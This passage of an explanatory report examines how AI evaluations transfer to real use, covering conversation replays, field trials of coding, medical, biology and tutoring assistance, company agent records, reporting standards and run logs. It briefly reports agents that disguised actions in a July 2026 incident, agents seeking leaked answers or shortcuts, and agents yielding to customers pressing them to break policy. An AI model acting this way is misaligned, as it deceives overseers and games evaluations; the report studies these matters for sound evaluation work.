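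Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also scored with Petri, the two rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97). This is odd, because Petri's invented scenarios target serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight, whereas WildChat is mostly everyday chat. The WildChat replay may pick up a broad tendency that also appears in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as giving in to bad requests too easily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which, but if it is the second, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious dangers.

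### Checks since the study

No outside group appears to have repeated the main test by early December 2026. Another developer could repeat it with its own logs, but independent researchers can't check OpenAI's forecasts because they can't see the real rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports no replication. Its summary gives the 92% figure but omits that it applies only to rates that changed substantially, and the article doesn't mention that the forecasts failed to beat a prediction of unchanged rates.

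For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published forecasts based on GPT-5.4's conversations. By the next system card, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates, so the GPT-5.5 release lacked the fifth step, which sets this method apart from an ordinary safety test. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing that system card in *GPT-5.6*, complains more broadly that changes in method prevent many measurements from being compared with those in earlier cards.

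The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol also need some caution. OpenAI highlighted changes that were significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories it tested. At that level, up to about one in ten categories with no real change will appear to have changed.

### What replay leaves out

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million, yet a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting the estimate to account for it. They still recommend adversarial testing for rare, severe harms, because the extra sampling would help only if the old conversations contain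 the situations that trigger the failure.

A forecast can also match the rate measured in production when both are wrong, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses half of the deceptive replies in each set, both rates will be half the true rate. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but detecting deception often depends on whether the model's reasoning reveals its intentions.

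Old conversations don't include new kinds of users or new uses by existing users. If a model gains a tool or becomes good enough to do work that people previously did themselves, users will ask it for things that nobody asked its predecessor. The small conversation-sample errors in the study come from successive GPT-5 models, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence about a larger change between models.

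People also adapt to a model's replies. If a new model is more willing to help with a borderline request, some users will push further in the next message, and others will learn to rely on it and stop checking its work. A simulation that ends after one reply includes neither reaction.

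## Field trials and records of real use

Replaying old conversations shows how a new model would reply, but evaluators have to study people using the system to learn what people do with the replies. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly decide who may use an AI system, or for which tasks, and compare the results. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results shows that the system had an effect. A usage record, such as a company's log of the tasks its agents completed, shows what happened, but evaluators can't tell from it what would have happened without the system.

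Randomised trials aren't always realistic. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, but the task was a toy fixture. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that most software work is unlike this task, and that models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

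### Experienced developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects for a trial on real work, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more work done. The trial avoided that problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

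The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so a survey of them would have shown a speed-up.

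Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five causes of the slowdown: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The sample was too small to establish any of these. If familiarity and project size matter, AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects.

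METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released between the two, and its horizon was also between theirs.

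A horizon in that range is compatible with the slowdown. The benchmark measures a model working alone, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have failed many two-hour tasks. The people who set the benchmark's times were also new to the code, so a task that took these developers two hours might have taken a newcomer much longer. The trial therefore shows that a good benchmark score didn't mean AI would save time for experts working on code they knew well, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's results were wrong for its own tasks.

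### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change in time.

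METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

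A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would save 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those four tasks, the trial covers the other seven and finds a saving of only about 7%.

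Meanwhile, benchmark scores rose quickly. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, four times its estimate for GPT-5. But as Lee points out, METR's interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. By early 2026, METR had trouble measuring progress both on its benchmark and in the field.

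Surveys are easier to run, but the first trial gives a reason to distrust them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI made their work about three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the first trial, which was running at about that time, found a slowdown. Both results could be correct, because the groups and the questions were different.

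### Capable models and inexperienced users

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports a trial of chatbots for medical advice, led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting to see a doctor. Some participants, chosen at random, used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The others used any source they liked.

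Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Models were scoring almost perfectly on medical licensing exams at the time, but those exams don't test whether a layperson can describe symptoms fully or pick out the important part of a reply. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures either. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might take more care or be more confused.

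A laboratory trial had a less clear result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work, which matters for biosecurity. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

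In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. At the time, models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues conclude that such tests may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main result gives little information about moderate effects. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis chosen after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that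 models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. The evidence therefore counts against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a modest one. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

Beginners did much better with models when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But as in the medical trial, the models often did better alone than when beginners used them. A model's score can therefore be a poor guide to what an untrained person will achieve with it, even on the same questions.

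### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

A field trial is usually more realistic than a benchmark, but its result may still not hold elsewhere. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone with 1,763 secondary school students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms were to use Gemini's tutoring feature for 12 hours over eight weeks. Students used it in pairs, in lessons their teachers planned and led. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, because the researchers randomised whole classrooms, with 24 in each group according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

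Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain. But the classrooms with Gemini also had tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson plan, and the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from the effects of these changes. Google likewise describes the intervention as an integrated approach in which teachers were essential.

Teacher-led lessons also got students to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the full 12 hours. Google says voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%. It estimates that completing the 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, more than the average gain for all students in those classrooms. A school that offered the tutor without building lessons around it could therefore see much less benefit.

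Even within Sierra Leone, students with higher starting scores gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation. If that relationship is linear, an average student gained about 0.26, but a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A ministry planning to use the tutor in weaker schools should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figure, even if everything else is the same. This is the same reweighting calculation as before, with starting scores in place of task types.

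### What a company's own record can support

AI developers also publish records of how their own staff use agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents completed research tasks unaided. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

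Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists broader categories, with rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Someone who relied on the 46% would greatly overestimate how often agents succeed at writing serving code.

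Most of these tasks have no automatic test, so someone or something has to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain cases. OpenAI has since updated its method, but leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the success rate. If an agent succeeded in 46% of the clear cases and a fifth of all cases were uncertain, its true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

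The success rate also depends on what counts as "unaided". In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting these as the agent's successes would make the rate much higher.

OpenAI also warned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if an agent always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, raising monitoring from a fifth of the work to half would increase its overall success rate from 36% to 52%, a gain of 16 points with no improvement in the agent.

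This bias is probably the opposite of the one in METR's second trial. There, developers held back tasks that AI could do especially well, which made AI look less useful. Researchers who can choose what to delegate will tend to keep for themselves the tasks that agents do badly, so the record will overstate how well agents would do on all of the researchers' work.

Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether agents speed up research as a whole. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. They were using agents more, but they also had more computing power. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That is good evidence that they value the agents, but weaker evidence that the agents speed up their work,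 because the developers in METR's first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

OpenAI's record directly supports the claim that its agents complete many substantial tasks in its own research, and it shows where they fail most often. It doesn't show how much the agents speed up the research, or how they would do at another company with different tools and less experience delegating work to them.

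In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from records of real use that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The gap is probably real, but its size depends on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. If one task in ten is impossible or too vague for anyone to finish, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such tasks, but has to estimate how common they are. At 50% the gap looks much smaller. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours, or about a fifth of METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus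 4.6. OpenAI's October models were newer, so a comparison using the same models might show a larger gap. But the benchmark's times come from people new to the code, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert, which alone could explain a fivefold gap.

Outsiders can rarely check a company's records, but some of the work is public. Epoch AI studied the code that engineers added to OpenAI's open repository for Codex. For each change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Anyone can inspect the code, but the time it would have taken without AI is a model's estimate, not a measurement.

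### Slow, costly and soon out of date

The main practical objection to field trials is that AI changes faster than researchers can run them. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and Anthropic had by then released Claude Opus 4.6. Models can also change during a trial. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and the students in Sierra Leone switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Google allowed the switch deliberately, because an ordinary classroom would also use the latest version. That is reasonable for deciding whether to adopt the product, but the result can't be attributed to either model alone.

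Trials also take much more of people's time than benchmarks do. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' work, or roughly $74,000 in pay at $150 an hour, not counting the researchers' time. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 participant hours and still produced only nine successes on its main measure. A benchmark run needs no participants, and evaluators can repeat it on the day a new model comes out.

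METR is considering several changes to its trials, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept working without AI, but would cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back their own, but those tasks would be less like their normal work. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would also solve that problem, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect.

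Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a shared system for studying how people use AI. FRAME, based at Virginia State University, plans to recruit large panels of people to work remotely on realistic tasks with commercial AI products. Panel members would describe how they used, adapted or gave up on a tool. A "metrics hub" would turn these accounts into regular indicators of how useful each product is, how much trouble it causes and how well it works across varied uses. Organisations would sponsor studies together instead of each building its own.

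The proposal divides evidence into three layers. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, pilots and user studies show what happens in one setting, and studies across many sites over time show which effects are general. The Sierra Leone trial shows why the third layer would be useful, since a ministry in another country can't tell from 12 schools in one district whether its own students would gain as much. Studies with people have been criticized as slow and manual, but Schwartz and Waters say central infrastructure will make them fast and repeatable. That is plausible, because recruiting people and building the test setup take much of the time, but the paper describes a plan and reports no results or costs.

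Remote panels would also miss some conditions of real use, because set tasks done at home don't reproduce a nurse's work on a ward or a developer's work on a project they have known for five years. FRAME would also study high-stakes risks through safer substitute tasks. Users' accounts can explain why a tool fails, but the developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time. To show that a product helps, FRAME would need to measure results directly and randomly assign some panel members to work without the product.

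## What evaluation reports disclose and what standards ask for

Readers can judge whether a result will apply in another setting only if the evaluators have described the test. Surveys of published results show that evaluators often leave out even basic details. Several standards and reporting forms now call for more detail.

### What published results leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined existing databases into one public record of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They then looked for the settings needed to repeat each test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, and the maximum output length. For agents, they also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

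At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agent result included the plan or the limits. In 180 cases, both the model's developer and an outside evaluator reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

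These figures cover only what the databases contain, and evaluators may have written down more. A temperature setting in the appendix of a developer's report counts as missing if nobody copied it into a database. The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or about three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies much of this documentation, so the median benchmark probably had no entry.

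Outside checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. Developers were most often the only source of results for agent benchmarks (15.1%), the kind people cite for coding agents, and rarely the only source for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

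Even a benchmark's name can be too vague. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The score was for a version called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis, and other versions and subsets could give different results.

Evaluation papers also often omit information needed to investigate a surprising score. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers on systems that combine several steps, such as searching for documents and then answering from them. Of these papers, 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

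### What two readers found in the same documents

Angulo and colleagues examined a smaller sample of 41 documents in more detail: 12 system cards, which developers publish with new models, 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. Two coders, who had not helped design the study, took the first capability score in each document's main text and looked for eight kinds of information about it. They gave each kind 2 for a full statement, 1 for a mention without the required detail, 0 for no mention, and "not applicable" where the information could not apply. One of the paper's authors then settled their disagreements. The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, while the figures for agreement between the coders cover 29 documents that they had not used for practice.

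| Information | Fully reported | At least mentioned | Coders gave the same code | Kappa | AC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores for subgroups of tasks | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
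| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Whether others can generate new test items | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The elicitation budget is the effort put into getting the model to perform well, such as the number of attempts and the computing allowance. To report it fully, a document had to identify the harness and give at least two further details. Nearly all the documents mentioned something relevant, but only five reported the budget fully. No document covered all five types of contamination.

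Angulo and colleagues predicted that system cards would report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers would. Four of the 19 benchmark papers reported them, but none of the 12 system cards did. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations, which leaves little room for the details of each. The coders had to use the first score in each document even if a later one was better documented, so the rates describe typical reporting rather than each document's best.

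Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 documents. If each marks half of the documents "present" and the rest "absent", chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.8. If each marks only five documents "present", and they choose different ones, they still agree on 90. But chance would now produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

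Angulo and colleagues used weighted kappa, which treats a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 2. Their kappas ran from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. The two kappas of 0.00 resemble the second example, since the coders gave almost every document a 0. AC2, which is less sensitive to rare categories, is high for those rows. The coders could therefore agree that information was absent, but there were too few positive cases to show whether they would agree on its presence. For subgroup scores and acquired contamination, AC2 is also below 0.6, the threshold the researchers set in advance, so agreement was poor by either measure.

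A single kappa can mislead because it depends on how researchers calculate chance agreement. In this study, weighted agreement averaged 0.759. Chance agreement averaged 0.693 when calculated separately for each field, which gives a kappa of about 0.21. Pooling the codes from all eight fields lowered chance agreement to 0.554 and raised kappa to 0.46, although the coders had agreed no more often. The pooled figure is probably fairer to compare with the 0.84 that one coder achieved when recoding five documents, because five documents are too few for a separate kappa in each field.

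Angulo and colleagues conclude that the coders differed mainly on when a field applies, not on what a document states. The results for the acquired contamination field fit this conclusion, since ten of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether the model had any way to obtain answers during the test. One coder marked the field "not applicable" for several agents that plainly had access to a code repository or similar resources. The researchers sent both coders the same clarification, but the coders still disagreed.

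Across all eight fields, however, only ten of the 98 disagreements involved a code of "not applicable". In the other 88, the coders disagreed about how much a document had disclosed. For example, one coder gave 11 documents credit for their descriptions of the harness, and the other did not. Unclear rules about how much detail is enough therefore seem to have caused more disagreement than unclear rules about when a field applies.

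Any labelling scheme could have the same problem. If outsiders assign labels from published reports, two labels may differ because the labellers judged differently, not because the tests differ. Evaluators who label their own tests have less to infer, because they know which harness they used, but they still have to judge whether a field applies and what counts as a close match to real use. Factual entries, such as a version number or whether the agent had network access, leave less room for disagreement than grades do.

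Coders can agree well when the categories are clear. For the review behind *Evaluation Cards*, two people sorted 730 recommendations by type and other features, with kappas of about 0.87 to 0.90, though that was a different and probably easier task. Angulo and colleagues had only one pair of coders, so they can't be sure whether the disagreement came from a faulty manual or from two people who happened to read it differently. They have since replaced the unclear passages with explicit rules but have not yet tested them. Nobody has tested how well coders agree on the four-class fidelity label either. A simple first test would be to have two people independently label the same fifty reports.

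### What standards ask about the test environment

AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, appears to have remained a draft since January. NIST notes that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and has since begun work on other methods. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft for organisations that want to build their own assessments. The November draft covers uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

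*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), builds on AI 800-2. The network's members have also written a series of posts, and the one on the Canadian government's website, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is about reporting. Two narrower documents are STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and the EU's code of practice, which is for developers of general-purpose models.

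| Document | Scope | What evaluators should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Define objectives and select suitable benchmarks |
| International Network's guidance | Automated tests of models; agents are outside its scope | Match "as far as is practical, the conditions under which the model will be used" |
| Canadian post | Evaluations in general | Describe the context of use, so that readers can infer "how broadly (or how narrowly)" results generalize |
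| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests | Report prompts, sampling, tools, harness and resource limits |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | General-purpose models | Demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" |

The EU requirement, which the International Network quotes in a footnote, is the most demanding on transfer because developers must demonstrate external validity. This takes evidence that results hold outside the test environment, not just a description of that environment. Such evidence will often be hard to find, since fewer than a third of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

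STREAM calls for more detail about how evaluators ran the model, including the number of runs and confidence intervals. But according to Angulo and colleagues, it doesn't require scores for subgroups of tasks and has no criterion for contamination. A test could therefore meet STREAM's criteria even if the model had seen the answers.

The Canadian post asks evaluators to disclose whether the test data are public or private, when the data were created, and any conflicts of interest. Like Truong and colleagues, it proposes that evaluators keep some test questions secret, such as those that could help someone make a weapon, but publish how they created and checked them. Governments or the model's developer could see more detail. A fidelity label can work the same way, because readers don't need to see a private task to learn that it came from a closed software project and that experts checked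 it.

The International Network also warns evaluators not to tune prompts and settings on the problems they use for the final score. It suggests, as a rough guide, using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final test. This makes the score fairer but less precise. If an evaluator divided SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems this way, a score of 80% on the remaining 100 to 150 would have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, compared with 3.5 points on all 500. A label should therefore state how many problems the evaluator kept for the final test.

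The International Network's guidance and the Canadian post both ask evaluators to think about real conditions, but neither provides a format for listing how the test differs from those conditions.

### A profile for each deployed agent

The fidelity statement that Hsu and colleagues require comes closest to such a format. It is part of the Agent Reliability Profile, a larger form they proposed for finance in September 2026. Each profile supports a claim about one agent as one firm has set it up. The claim covers the agent's tier of autonomy, where it works, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

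The actions fall into 12 classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. For a coding agent, opening a pull request is reversible, merging the code is partly reversible, and releasing it to production counts as irreversible. A firm could therefore claim that its agent is reliable at opening pull requests without claiming that it can safely merge them.

Profiles use three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the firm compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests there. Each of the claim's four parts has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of these. This is another weakest-link rule, but the profile also shows all four levels, so a reader can see where the evidence is weak.

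Firms also need evidence that human approval works as a safeguard. If reviewers approve almost everything without thinking, Hsu and colleagues would put the agent in a higher tier of autonomy than its settings suggest. They recommend measuring how long reviewers take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A firm can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals that are blocked from taking effect, and see whether reviewers catch them. For Stripe's agent-written pull requests, such checks would help show how much protection the human review provides.

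A profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that invalidate it sooner, such as a new class of action, the removal of an important control, or a new model that could behave differently. A benchmark score usually has neither, although the same changes can make it a poor guide to the current product.

The draft's most useful rule is that each result must come with a statement of fidelity. The methods section requires this, but the table of a profile's minimum contents mentions such a statement only for agents tested in a shared reference environment. Hsu and colleagues also don't define how close a match has to be, so two assessors could describe the same test differently, as Angulo and colleagues' coders did. The draft doesn't report any trial of the forms.

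### How engineers rate simulations

NASA developed a standard for judging how far to trust models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The 2008 version rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, the simulation's record in past use and the qualifications of the people involved. The highest level for validation requires results that agree with real-world data, while agreement with experiments on simpler problems earns a lower level. On a scale like this, a benchmark that nobody has compared with real work would get a low rating for validation, even if many models had taken it.

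Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40, a 2018 standard for simulations of medical devices, engineers need stronger evidence for a simulation when the risk of using it is higher. They first state the question and the context in which they will use the simulation. They then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

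The same reasoning applies to a coding score. If a maintainer reviews every patch, accepting a patch depends little on the agent's benchmark result, so modest evidence may be enough to start using the agent. The same score needs much more support if the agent will work unattended, because the score may then be one of the main reasons for trusting the agent, and a mistake could do more damage.

AI reports rarely rate how well a benchmark has predicted real results or state how strong the evidence should be for a particular decision. Hsu and colleagues have borrowed some of this approach by recommending stronger evidence for riskier agents. They cite SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving, as a model for the autonomy tiers, and the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying computer security, as a precedent for graded levels of evidence.

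Engineers can also use physics to predict, in many cases, which differences between a simulation and reality will matter. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for identifying which features of a coding test an agent's success depends on.

### Why evaluators should keep and read run logs

A label describes the conditions evaluators meant to create. To find out what happened in a particular run, someone has to read its log, which records the agent's instructions and actions, the responses of its tools, and the grader's decision. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that without logs, evaluators can't tell whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, whether that ability will be useful in practice, or whether the agent did something dangerous during the run.

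Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents act as customer service staff and a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the airline's policy and make changes in a database. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models and measured how often each succeeded at a task in all five attempts. Using the logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

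These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). The rise to 40.0% doesn't prove that the excluded tasks were faulty, because very hard tasks could produce an equally low score, and Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Better evidence is that the researchers checked each task manually and that another team had already found many of the same problems.

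In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also show that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but an airline would want to know about a difference of that size before choosing an agent.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what they want to learn, make sure the log contains the necessary information, check any automatic labels against human judgment, and measure how the labelled behaviour relates to success. The last step can change the conclusion. If an agent looks for leaked answers mostly in attempts that it goes on to fail, the behaviour is worrying but has probably done little to raise the score.

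The claim determines how careful the labelling has to be. If evaluators want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, so the main danger is missing them. If they want to know how much a behaviour affects the success rate, false alarms also matter.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make this work unnecessary, as some people claim, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. Others think an agent that succeeds by a shortcut has still succeeded, because only the outcome matters. That is reasonable if the same shortcut will be available in real use. But an agent that copies a bug's published fix from a project's later history has shown little about how it will handle a bug nobody has fixed yet.

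A stronger objection is that people often need language models to read long logs, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the original task, and that reading some logs closely can be more useful than extra runs. That seems right when people check a sample of the labels. But a log may be incomplete or misleading, as in the July 2026 incident, in which agents disguised some of their actions.

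The International Network likewise says that evaluators should keep full logs, including those of any language model used as a grader. They should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the evaluation code, because a log may be impossible to interpret without them. It advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs and unusual outputs in particular, but also a sample of ordinary successes, where they are most likely to find shortcuts that raised the score.

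The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, have begun to publish logs. Public logs can expose test material to future models or reveal private information, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details where possible and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

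## A label filled in for one coding result

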